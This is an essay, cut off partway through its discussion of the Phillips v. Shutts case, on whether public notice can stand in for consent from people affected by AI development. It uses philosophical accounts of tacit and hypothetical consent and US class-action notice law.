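# Can public disclosure stand in for the consent of people affected by AI?

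## What consent does, and whom AI affects without asking

Consent is a person's informed and voluntary permission, and it makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be an assault without the patient's consent. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do many things that might seem to require such consent. They train models on other people's writing and photographs, deploy them in places where people cannot easily avoid them, and decide which values a model will follow. Nobody could ask every person these decisions affect.

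Public disclosure is information addressed to the general public rather than to particular people, such as a web page, an advertisement or a published policy. A developer can announce a plan this way, invite objections and go ahead if few people object. Whether that can ever substitute for consent depends on what consent is for and who is affected without being asked.

### Permission and its conditions

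The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has described consent as a power that looks close to magic. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), Hurd writes that a person can, with a nod, remove a barrier to what others may do. Hurd's review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent* gives the example that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties. The guest walks through the same door as an intruder would, but the host has released the guest from a duty to stay out.

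A yes does not always have this effect. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, sets out the conditions that writers on medical ethics usually require. The person must have the capacity to decide, must receive the relevant information, must understand it, must act voluntarily, and must actually give consent. European data protection law has a similar list. Consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time, as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?*

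Acting voluntarily normally means having a real option to refuse, and philosophers disagree about how good that option has to be. A patient whose only alternative is death can still validly accept an unpleasant drug, so a lack of attractive alternatives does not seem to invalidate consent by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a proposal to ask whether the offer itself unfairly took options away. By that test, consent is in doubt when an employer adds a monitoring tool and tells staff to accept it or resign, because the employer has removed the option of keeping the job unmonitored, while the drug company took no options from the patient.

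People can also be informed without understanding. Patients regularly misunderstand what doctors tell them, and if valid consent needs full understanding, much of ordinary medicine proceeds without valid consent. Some philosophers therefore hold that a doctor need only take reasonable steps to explain the purpose, risks and alternatives, provided the patient grasps roughly what is going to happen. Dougherty finds this too simple, and ties disclosure to a duty to put people in a good enough position to choose. If a patient who is unwilling to become sterile agrees to have his prostate removed because his physician didn't mention that this causes sterility, the physician cannot rely on the signed form. Disclosure is thus one part of consent, and the only part a developer supplies by publishing its plans.

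Not everything that affects people needs their consent. Changes to traffic rules alter who dies on the roads, but nobody thinks each citizen must agree to them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the need for consent as a matter of degree. It grows with the risk, the size of the impact, how controversial the values at stake are, how private the intrusion is, and how "conflicted and unsupervised" the person acting is. An AI company that profits from its own decision and has no outside reviewer is both conflicted and unsupervised, which strengthens the need for consent even where the risk to each person is small.

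### Control, protection, respect and answerability

*Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert, Eyal and colleagues, 2017) lists seven functions of consent in medical trials, some of them specific to research, such as satisfying regulators. Four broader functions also apply in other settings: consent gives people control, protects them from harm, shows them respect, and makes somebody answerable to them. Separating these functions matters because a substitute may serve one well and another not at all.

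Consent most obviously gives people control over whether something happens to them. Dickert and colleagues distinguish this control from authorisation. A young child can refuse to join a study, and so controls whether researchers enrol them, but cannot authorise the study. A right to opt out may give adults only this kind of control. They can stop something from happening, but if they do nothing, it is far from clear that they have authorised it.

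Consent protects people because they know things about their own lives that no reviewer knows. Somebody who hears that an interview will cover past drug use may realise that it would be traumatic for them. Of the things consent does, protection is often the easiest for other safeguards to provide. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that legal and technical protections may do more for these patients than a consent form would.

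Asking for consent also shows people respect, which is harder to replace. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) gives the case of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. Even if the clothes are good, he argues, the teenagers have reason to feel humiliated, because people in their position normally make that choice, and losing it marks them as not competent to do so. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, similarly objects to treating consent as only a way to control what others may do, since how people secure that control also matters to their relationships. An AI developer that correctly guesses what people would have accepted has still left them out of the decision.

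Consent's role in making people answerable depends on communication. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, reconstructs a 2015 argument by Dougherty that people must be able to confront anyone who oversteps the terms of their consent, which requires both sides to know those terms. Public disclosure can partly serve this purpose, since a published policy gives outsiders something to hold a company to. But accountability also depends on whether the people who receive a disclosure can impose consequences, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whose Risks Count?*, their study of what companies disclose about AI.

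### A gym and its lockers

Several other practices resemble consent, and an example from Scanlon helps distinguish them. A gym that is going out of business notifies its members that it will give anything left in the lockers after April 1 to charity. One member means to collect a tennis racquet, forgets, and loses it.

If the manager had asked this member for permission to give the racquet away, and the member had understood and agreed, that would have been consent. The member instead got individual notice, which is a message sent to a named person about something that affects that person. A poster in the gym's window would have been public disclosure, even if every member walked past it. The gym's rule is an opt-out, because the manager gives the racquet away unless its owner acts. If the gym had given away only what members offered, the rule would have been an opt-in. If the manager had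 held a meeting to hear which charity the members preferred, that would have been consultation, which leaves the decision with the manager.

Real arrangements mix these. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *From Clicks to Consensus* that California's consumer privacy law relies on a right to opt out, while the GDPR uses opt-in where consent is the legal basis. Their proposed "consent assembly", which has not yet been tried, would combine consultation and consent by having randomly selected people hear from the different sides and decide on behalf of everyone affected.

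Scanlon thinks the gym acts justifiably because the forgetful member had a choice under decent conditions, even if the member never actually chose or agreed to anything. This principle makes it easier to justify relying on notices, but it has limits. A gym owner has to take only so much trouble over old shoes. Where the stakes are very high, as when someone signs away a large part of their property, perhaps only a conscious and explicit agreement protects people enough.

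The member at least got a letter. Suppose the racquet belonged to a friend who had lent it and never joined the gym. The friend gets no letter, has no reason to look at the window, and has had no meaningful choice. Many of the people AI affects are in the friend's position.

### Four groups of people

How far a developer could ask people, or even tell them, varies a great deal from group to group.

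| Group | Can the developer identify them? | Can it reach them? | Can it let them leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an account | Yes, at least by account | Yes, by individual notice | Yes, by closing the account |
| People whose work or data it uses | Sometimes | Some by name, most only by public disclosure | Before training; hardly afterwards |
| People whom a system judges or observes | Rarely, though the organisation using the system often can | Mostly through that organisation | Seldom |
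| Everyone exposed to wider effects | No | Only by public disclosure | No |

Account holders are easy to ask for consent, but an account holder may be a child or someone who cannot read the language of the notice.

How easily a developer can identify the people whose work or data it uses depends on the material. A novel has its author's name on the cover, while a photograph may show five people and name none of them. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, gives these people no notice. If someone withdraws before training, the developer can drop the file, but removing its influence afterward may mean training the model again, and even that may leave traces.

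The people an AI system judges or observes often have no dealings with its developer. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, lists patients, students, employees, delivery drivers and immigrants among those with little or no control over the technology that targets them. Any notice has to go through the hospital or employer that knows their names, which may have its own reasons for not sending one. Sometimes there is no such intermediary. Clearview AI collected billions of images from social media and other websites without informing the people in them, and used the images to build a facial recognition tool that police forces adopted. Those people both supplied the data and became searchable through it, so one person can belong to several affected groups at once.

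The last group has no clear boundary. Allmendinger and colleagues report that independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic in November 2024, after Google changed its search algorithms. Google could in principle have written to the outlets, but hardly to everyone in Turkey who would have been better informed had the outlets kept their readers. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI in city planning, which affects residents, workers and visitors who never use the system. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system faces the public, and for the purposes of giving notice, everyone may as well be counted as one.

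Developers do not make up for this by consulting the people affected. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies involve outsiders during development mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. Bodies such as the OECD and the UN instead call for shifting decision power towards affected communities, and the study found a "strong disconnect" between their guidance and company practice. It also cites earlier research by Groves and colleagues, in which practitioners rarely reported any participation by the general public at their workplace, even though the researchers had picked people who favoured the idea.

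Existing disclosure also does little for the last group, whom only public disclosure can reach. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had listed in their US securities filings. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches. They did so for only 2% of harms to social systems, the kind this group suffers, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. Companies write these filings for investors and publish plenty elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't measure everything a developer discloses. But the explanation offered for the gap, that no single person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone, probably applies to other forms of disclosure too.

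### Training, deployment and values

Developers make three kinds of choices that raise the problem of consent. The choice of what to train on mainly affects people whose work or data goes into the model, and the decision that matters most to them is made before anyone has seen a product. The choice of what to deploy, and where, affects the people the system will judge or observe, as well as its users and bystanders. The third choice, called value specification, is which values, priorities and rules to train a model to follow. It affects users first, but when a very large number of people consult the same model, its priorities can also affect what everyone else hears.

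When a company chooses an AI's values, people may also object in a way they wouldn't to a copied photograph. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that people may reject systems that work well because they cannot see who wrote the rules or why the rules bind them. Publishing the rules answers part of that objection, but it doesn't explain why this particular company got to write them.

### What "substitute" might mean

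The claim that public disclosure can substitute for consent could mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

They might mean that disclosure is *evidence that people agreed*. The gym put up a poster, nobody complained, and the manager concludes that the members were content. This is a factual claim about the members, usually that they gave tacit consent by staying silent or inactive when they could have objected. The claim fails if they never saw the poster.

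They might instead mean that disclosure is *one part of a procedure that justifies acting without agreement*. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), imagines town officials who must move hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. They pick a remote site, build fences, wet the material down, cover the trucks and do the work when few people are about. They also warn the public through newspapers, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks. One man never hears the warnings and is exposed to the waste on his usual walk. Scanlon holds that the officials have still done enough for him, even though he never agreed to the risk, because they had made exposure extremely unlikely and could not have reduced the risk further without inordinate expense. A low number of objections matters much less here than it would to someone claiming agreement. The fences and covered trucks matter more,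 and so does the fact that leaving the waste in place would have been worse. Defenders of opt-out organ donation can argue similarly, pointing to the huge benefit to recipients and the far lower harm to the dead without claiming that everyone agreed.

Or they might mean that disclosure is *sufficient alone*, as in the town with signs but no fences, or the gym with a poster but no letters. Publication would then be enough whatever the purpose or other safeguards, and however few people were likely to hear of it. Hardly anyone would defend this view if it were stated outright, but a company relies on it when it changes a policy on its website and answers every later complaint by pointing to the page.

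## When silence after an announcement counts as agreement

Many websites treat continued use as acceptance of their terms. John Locke made much the same argument about governments in the seventeenth century, and the replies to him help explain when a company may count silence as agreement.

### A highway and a ship

Locke (1689), in *Second Treatise of Government*, holds that only their own consent can put people under a government's power. Since hardly anyone has sworn to obey the country they live in, he argues that people consent tacitly by enjoying what it provides. A landowner does so, and so does a lodger who stays for a week or somebody "barely travelling freely on the highway". In effect, he writes, being in the territory is enough.

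Locke also limits tacit consent. The duty to obey "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so a landowner who sells may join another commonwealth, and only an express promise makes anyone a permanent member. A website that relied on Locke would therefore have to give back whatever users had granted once they left. But after people close their accounts, their posts still influence the models trained on them.

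Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), objects that people can consent in this way only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their ruler, and it would be absurd to infer a choice from someone who denies having one. He also doubts that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to move abroad. He writes that one might as well claim a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume also thinks a lack of complaints proves little, and imagines a usurper whose disciplined troops keep everyone quiet for ten or twelve years while the people loathe him throughout.

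Hume accepts one case as close to real tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. Somebody who opens an account today, having read that the site trains AI on posts, resembles this foreigner. Somebody who joined in 2010 to share holiday photographs did so under different terms and was already a user when the new ones arrived. Unlike the passenger in Hume's ship example, they can leave without drowning, so the example doesn't settle whether staying is consent. The answer depends partly on what they would lose by leaving.

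### A board meeting

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agrees that few people have tacitly consented to their government, but thinks tacit consent is real and fairly common elsewhere. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday rather than Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented tacitly, by staying silent, but just as fully as if they had shouted "aye", so they have to turn up on Tuesday.

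Silence has this effect only under five conditions, which he first set out in a 1976 article:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

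Without the first three conditions, silence might only mean that somebody missed the question, didn't know how to answer it or thought there was more time. The other two ensure that people could have objected. The chairman would break both if he asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Requiring a perfect back handspring would break only the fourth. But silence would still be consent if a board member was nervous about speaking up or afraid of losing a lift to the station. Simmons admits that the fifth condition is disputable, because silence under threat could be called genuine consent that doesn't bind. On either view, the person making the threat gains no rights from it.

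A traveller on Locke's highway meets almost none of these conditions. Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with acts that merely "imply" it. Some of these acts show that a person would have consented if asked. Others bind people as though they had consented, as when somebody joins a baseball game and so has to accept the umpire's decisions. The player never agreed to anything, and any duty to accept those decisions comes from fairness to the others in the game.

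A company might also argue that people who enjoy a free service owe something in return. On the standard account of such duties, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, people who benefit from a joint enterprise must follow its rules when their turn comes, but they owe this to the other participants, who have followed the rules. Users of a social network may therefore owe each other some restraint about spam without owing the company their posts. Rawls added that people must have accepted the benefits. Simmons illustrates the difference with a kidnapper who injects his victim with a drug that turns out to make the victim cleverer and stronger, so that the victim benefits without having accepted anything. People who benefit from AI in the general way that everyone benefits from new technology are often in a similar position.

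Opinion surveys don't establish consent either, because they measure attitudes and consent is an act. A company may know that most of its users like its AI features even if it never asked them to agree to those features. People can also consent to something they dislike.

### Thirty days' notice

Suppose a social network emails its account holders that it will start training an AI model on their public posts in 30 days. Meta has sent notices broadly like this. Silence can amount to consent for some recipients but not others, because the five conditions concern what each person knows and can do.

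Awareness is probably the hardest condition to meet. Recipients have to know about the plan, and also that the company will treat doing nothing as permission. If the email goes to a spam folder, they learn neither. If they open one with the subject line "We're updating our privacy policy", they may learn only about the plan, since it reads like news of a decision the company has already made. As Hume would point out, people who think they have no say in the matter haven't chosen anything by keeping quiet. The chairman could see that his board members were awake and had heard him. The company knows that it sent the email, and perhaps that somebody opened it, but not whether they understood what their silence would mean.

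Thirty days is plenty for somebody who reads the message on the first day, but the period may end before someone who is in hospital, or who checks the account twice a year, hears of it. The company must also tell people how to object. A link in the email would be enough, but a line deep inside the linked policy probably would not.

The end date should be easy for the company to state, but it should also explain what users can no longer do after that date. If the objection form stays open but only keeps posts out of later models, a user who finds it still working on day 40 could reasonably believe they were in time.

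A single switch in the account settings makes objecting easy. A form that demands written reasons and a copy of a passport makes it unreasonably hard, and somebody who has forgotten the password to an old account may not be able to object at all. Using one switch takes only a minute, but a user, unlike someone in a boardroom, may get separate notices from dozens of companies, each with its own switch. The more notices people get, the less any one company can infer from a person who didn't respond.

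If the company leaves an objector's posts out and changes nothing else, the objector loses almost nothing. But if the only way to refuse is to close the account, the case looks more like emigration, which Simmons discusses at length. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens claiming that any adult citizen who dislikes them may leave with all his property, so whoever stays has agreed to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman defended this sort of argument, arguing that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary. Simmons replies that most people treasure home, family and friends above all, and can't take these with them when they leave.

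A social network can similarly let departing users download their photographs, but they can't take their friends with them. Losing those connections is a nuisance for a casual user, perhaps like losing the lift to the station. For a shopkeeper whose customers all come through the site, the loss may be serious enough that silence doesn't show agreement.

A company could do all this well, with the question in the subject line, the opt-out switch and the deadline in the email, and no penalty for refusing. It would then have the consent of everyone who read the email and decided to leave things as they were, but it could not tell them apart from people who never saw it. Simmons allows that people can confirm afterwards that they meant their silence as consent, so the company could write again and ask, but it would then be running an opt-in.

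Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke more forgivingly, treating tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. On that reading, the company could go ahead until a particular user showed that the message never arrived. But a successful rebuttal should make some difference. The company can remove the user's posts before training, but a user who proves a year later that they never agreed may find that little can be done.

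Philosophers also disagree about what a silent reader must have in mind. Simmons requires an intention to consent, which Joseph Raz thought too strict. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives his example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People typically go in to enjoy the park, without thinking about taking on obligations. Raz requires only that people act, or fail to act, believing that this will change what others may do and that observers will understand it that way. Under his definition, a user who reads and understands the email and does not object has consented, even if they only wanted to keep posting. Users who never read the email have not consented under either definition.

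The email also can't obtain consent from people who appear in the posts but have no account. For Simmons, consenting means giving someone else a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A user who lets the network train on a family photograph can therefore waive their own objection, but not that of a cousin who appears in it.

### How much the notice has to explain

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving specific norms. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the rule against cutting people, for this surgeon and this purpose. Other rules stay in force, so the surgeon still may not lie to the patient or try a different procedure. The patient needs to know whatever bears on the rule being waived. Full disclosure isn't a sensible standard, since any description of an operation could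 always be more detailed. A company might reply that informed consent by email is impossible because few recipients could follow an account of how training works, but Manson and O'Neill reject the assumption that consent requires a full account.

If they are right, the email can be short. It can leave out the mathematics of training, but it needs to identify what the company would otherwise have no right to do, such as copying people's posts for a purpose they never had in mind and building a product from the copies. "We may use your content to improve our services" is short, but a reader could not work out from it what they were giving up.

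Manson and O'Neill are more demanding in another respect. They argue that asking for consent requires communicating information, not just disclosing it, and that communication succeeds only if a particular audience can follow what it is told and respond. So on their view a company can say less, but it can't ask for consent by posting the text on a page that hardly anyone visits.

### What people would have agreed to

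A company that can't show that people agreed may claim instead that they would have agreed if asked. This is hypothetical consent, and its best-known use is in John Rawls's political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his thought experiment as a general agreement by free and equal people on the basic terms of cooperation for their society. The parties don't know their own talents, tastes or social position, so they can't choose terms that favour themselves.

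Dworkin answered in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", not even a pale form of an actual one. Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can point out that they would both have agreed to throw it in if somebody had raised the possibility before the game. But that doesn't mean the second player has promised anything. It only shows that throwing the hand in is so plainly fair that no one would object unless they had a winning hand.

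In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday. People who posted stories or computer code fifteen years ago may be in the same position. Many would probably have let anyone copy their work for free, when few of them imagined it would be worth money as training data. By Dworkin's argument, their willingness then doesn't give a developer the right to copy it for free now.

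He makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think the man would accept a transfusion. The man was already inclined to accept when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being asked. A developer would need equally good evidence of what particular people want today, and if it can reach them by email, it can ask them.

Defenders of hypothetical consent don't usually claim that it binds people as a promise would. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that most moral rules never depended on actual consent. A rule against needless harm applies to people whether or not they agree to it, so it is no objection that the agreement behind it is imaginary. In *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Stark also argues that hypothetical consent can make political arrangements legitimate even if it can't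 create an obligation to obey. A developer might likewise be able to defend its general policy on training data as fair, though it couldn't tell any particular author that they have given up the right to complain.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent*, also thinks the objections fail, and distinguishes two things people may want when they want autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is, roughly, having what happens in one's life fit one's own deepest commitments. Suppose a developer leaves a community's sacred songs out of a training set because it correctly thinks the community would object. The developer has respected the community's commitments without giving it a say.

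I find it hard to see, on any of these views, what work an announcement does.

If terms are fair because sensible people would accept them, publishing them doesn't make them fairer. But a company that claims everyone would have agreed is making a prediction, and publishing the terms can show that the prediction is wrong, because people can reply that they would have refused.

### When everyone has a veto

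Even better notices would not make it practical to get actual consent from everyone affected. Locke observed that illness and business would always keep some people away from a public assembly, and that those who came would disagree, so the consent of every individual was "next to impossible ever to be had". His solution was for people to agree unanimously, when they form a society, to let the majority decide from then on. The people affected by an AI company have never formed such a society with it.

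Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, applies the point to modern technology. If imposing a risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could stop all driving in their town, and any driver could stop the resident from heating a house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". He has also argued that nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough to ask them, and that asking for consent gives people a finished proposal to accept or reject when they should have helped develop the alternatives.

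Hypothetical consent doesn't solve this problem, because what people would agree to depends on how the designer of the thought experiment has them reason about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk compares Rawls with the economist John Harsanyi. Rawls's parties don't know their chances of ending up in any given position, so they choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. Harsanyi's parties know that if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each has a 20% chance of being one, and they choose the society that is best on average.

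Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when they may override it. If they could do so whenever the total benefits outweighed the risks, a factory could poison its neighbours for the good of everybody else. But nearly all traffic would have to stop if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers accept the danger from each other's cars, and somebody who lives beside one factory uses products from another far away. A society could meet this condition, however, and still give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society. So he adds a requirement of justice, and proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

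This rule gives public disclosure little support. A developer could advertise a plan widely and still break the rule by loading the risks onto one group. Taken literally, the rule could even permit a fair plan that nobody had heard of. In practice, it would be hard to establish fairness in secret, because the people who bear a risk often know best what they are getting for it, and a company that judges its own plan has an interest in the outcome. These are good reasons to hear from those people early, while the plan can still change, or to have somebody independent decide, and a notice with a deadline does neither.

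The argument from vetoes also applies only where one person's refusal would stop everyone else. If one resident could ban cars, nobody in town could drive, but a user who keeps their own posts out of a training set doesn't stop others from contributing theirs. Hansson accepts that consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. So his argument is more useful to a developer that has to choose one set of default values for a model than to one that could let each user choose. If so many users refused that the model became much worse, the developer would face something closer to a stalemate, and it would also have learned that their earlier silence hadn't meant agreement.

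### Rules that can survive publication

Immanuel Kant and John Rawls both give publicity a moral role, which might seem to support a company that publishes its policy. Kant's test, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. He reasons that if a plan would fail once people heard of it, because they would all resist, it must threaten them with some injustice. One of his examples is a ruler who makes promises to other states but intends to break them when convenient. No state would deal with a ruler who announced this. A company that collected private messages and counted on nobody noticing would also fail the test.

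Passing Kant's publicity test proves much less than failing it, as Kant recognised. Those with overwhelming power do not need to hide their principles, since nobody can stop them. A platform whose users have no comparable alternative has a milder form of this power, and can publish harsh terms without losing many users. The test also concerns whether a principle could be made public, not whether any particular person has been notified of it.

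Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires principles of justice to be ones that everyone in a society can know and recognise as its shared rules. This publicity condition rules out any principle that works only while people are ignorant of it. But it is one of five formal conditions, along with generality, universality, finality and the ability to rank competing claims, and Rawls notes that all five together exclude none of the traditional theories of justice. Meeting them is therefore not enough to justify a principle. Utilitarianism, for example, meets all five, and Rawls spends much of the book arguing against it.

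Kant adds a second principle that comes closer to a positive test. He thinks that principles that *need* publicity to achieve their aim agree with both right and politics, since they can succeed only with the public's trust. A vaccination campaign might be a modern example, because it fails if nobody hears about it. An opt-out from AI training is a poor fit, since the company gets more data when fewer people know about it.

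## When courts let a notice bind people who never answered

Courts in the United States regularly end the legal claims of people who never answered a letter about the case, and sometimes of people who never received one. They mostly do this in class actions, lawsuits in which a few people represent a large group and the result binds members who take no part. A judge can't ask a million customers for permission to settle their claims, so American judges have had to decide what kind of notice is an adequate substitute.

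The rules on when a notice can bind people who never answered it apply to courts, not companies. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process stops the state from taking someone's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, but it doesn't restrict a private company that edits its privacy policy. Much of the judges' reasoning still applies to anyone who wants to rely on people's silence.

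### A trust fund and a newspaper

By the 1940s, banks found small trusts too expensive to run. New York let them pool many trusts into one fund if they regularly presented the fund's accounts to a court. Once the court had approved the accounts, nobody with an interest in the fund could sue the bank for mismanaging it during the period the accounts covered.

The Central Hanover Bank and Trust Company set up such a fund in 1946, with 113 trusts and nearly $3 million. When it presented its first accounts the next year, it notified the beneficiaries by advertising in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The advertisement listed the trusts but not their beneficiaries, and New York law required nothing more. The court appointed Kenneth Mullane to represent everyone with an interest in the fund's income, and he objected that an advertisement wasn't enough.

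Writing for the US Supreme Court majority in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, Jackson (1950) reasoned that a right to be heard is worth little to people who don't know there is a case. Notice must therefore be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances," to tell them about it and let them object. A "mere gesture" is not enough, and the sender must use means that someone "desirous of actually informing the absentee" might reasonably adopt.

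Jackson also asked whether the advertisement would satisfy a businessman who was careful with money but wanted to get information to people whose addresses he had on file. It plainly wouldn't, since only chance would lead even a local resident to small print at the back of a newspaper. The same question applies to a platform that announces a new subscription by email, banner and phone notification, but announces a new use of people's data by editing a web page. The company evidently knows how to reach its users and has chosen not to.

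The bank's duty depended on whom it was trying to reach. The advertisement was enough for beneficiaries it could not identify or locate with reasonable diligence. Jackson accepted that they would probably never see it, but no other method was much more likely to work. He also excused the bank from searching for people with remote or future interests who hadn't come to its attention in the ordinary course of business, because constant searches would have used up the savings from pooling. But the bank was already sending regular payments to many of the beneficiaries, so they were entitled to a letter at the same addresses. The bank had mailed them a copy of the relevant law when it first invested their money, but a mailing months or years before the accounts came to court didn't count.

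On this reasoning, a developer that has its users' email addresses can't rely on a blog post to notify them. A developer that has copied millions of anonymous web pages seems to have a better excuse, since it doesn't know whom to write to, but that was only part of why Jackson accepted weak notice for missing beneficiaries. The state also had a strong interest in closing trustees' accounts, which it could never do if one untraceable person could keep them open. The developer would need a comparable reason for going ahead without the people it can't find, and advertising to them doesn't provide one.

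Jackson was also concerned about who else might have warned the beneficiaries. Courts had long accepted newspaper notices alongside the seizure of property, since if an officer seizes a ship, somebody on board will presumably tell the owner. The beneficiaries' caretaker was the bank, which had become their adversary because the case was about its own conduct. Nobody expected Mullane, who represented the beneficiaries, to contact them either. An employer that has to tell its staff about monitoring software is in a similar position to the bank.

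The bank didn't have to reach everybody. The beneficiaries all had the same kind of small interest in the fund, and if one persuaded the court that the bank had been careless, they would all benefit. So a notice that reached most of the people who might object would probably protect the rest.

This argument for excusing an imperfect notice works only when one person's objection can change the result for everyone. If a user objects to AI training and the company removes that user's posts, the users who missed the email are no better off. But a successful objection to a plan for facial recognition cameras in a railway station also protects passengers who never heard of the plan. A notice that misses some people is therefore easier to excuse when somebody with the power to stop a plan is considering objections to the whole of it than when each person has to opt out separately. The people who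 object also need to want roughly what the others want. Somebody who complains that a chatbot is too cautious doesn't help a parent who thinks it isn't cautious enough.

Justice Burton dissented. These trusts could join a common fund only if the documents that created them allowed it, and he thought the Constitution let each state decide whether beneficiaries needed further notice.

### Two and a quarter million letters

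Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts. Since 1966 it has allowed suits for money on behalf of everyone in a group except those who ask to leave. The people bringing such a suit must give the best notice practicable, including individual notice to every member they can identify with reasonable effort.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974) shows how strict this requirement is. Eisen, an investor, claimed that two brokerages had overcharged people who traded fewer than a hundred shares at a time on the New York Stock Exchange. His own stake was $70. The class had about six million members, and computer records could identify 2.25 million of them. Writing to those 2.25 million at ten cents a letter would cost $225,000.

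The trial judge came up with a cheaper plan. For $21,720, notices would go to brokerages, large bank trust departments, about 2,000 frequent traders and another 5,000 traders picked at random, with advertisements in the *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers for everyone else. This was a sensible way to find out whether anybody objected, and Jackson's argument about reaching most objectors partly supports it. The judge also decided that Eisen would probably win, and ordered the defendants to pay 90% of the bill.

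The Supreme Court rejected both parts of the plan. Every identifiable member had to get an individual notice, and Eisen had to pay for it. He had argued that the cost would end the case, and that letters were pointless because nobody would bother to leave a class over such a small sum. The Court answered that nothing in the rule let judges adjust notice "to fit the pocketbooks of particular plaintiffs". He had also argued that good representation made notice unnecessary. The Court replied that, by that logic, he wouldn't have needed to notify anybody, but the rule required both good representation and notice.

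Eisen had always refused to pay for the letters, so the suit could not continue for the whole class. The Court had observed that no competent lawyer would take such a case to recover $70, so investors lost their only practical way of getting their money back. A real objection to strict notice rules is that their expense can block the claims of the people they are supposed to protect.

The objection is weaker when a company gives notice of its own plans. Eisen was trying to recover money for other people at his own expense, while a developer that trains on its users' posts expects to profit from them. Emailing each user also costs far less than ten cents.

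The decision rests on the wording of Rule 23, which requires individual notice only in class actions for money of the kind Eisen brought. The requirement doesn't cover suits seeking an order that changes how a defendant treats a whole group, as in many civil rights cases. Members of such a class usually have no right to leave either, because a company can't easily keep an unlawful hiring policy for one applicant and drop it for the rest. An AI model's default values are similarly hard to change for one person at a time. People who can't leave individually depend more heavily on their representatives and the judge.

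### Royalties in Kansas

Phillips Petroleum paid royalties to the owners of land from which it took natural gas. In the 1970s it raised its prices while a federal regulator was still deciding whether to approve the increases, and it withheld the owners' share of the increases until they were approved. It eventually paid the owners over $11 million, but without interest. Irl Shutts and two other owners sued for the interest in a Kansas court on behalf of 33,000 people, whose claims averaged $100.

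Each owner was sent a first-class letter that described the case and included a form for opting out. Some 3,400 people, about one in ten, returned the form. The post office couldn't deliver 1,500 of the letters, and the court excluded those owners too. That left 28,100 class members, most of whom had no connection with Kansas.

Phillips argued that failing to return a form isn't consent, so Kansas had no power over owners from other states unless they had opted in. The company had reason to defend the rights of people who were suing it, because if the judgment didn't bind the absent owners, Phillips could win the case and then have to fight the same claims again somewhere else.

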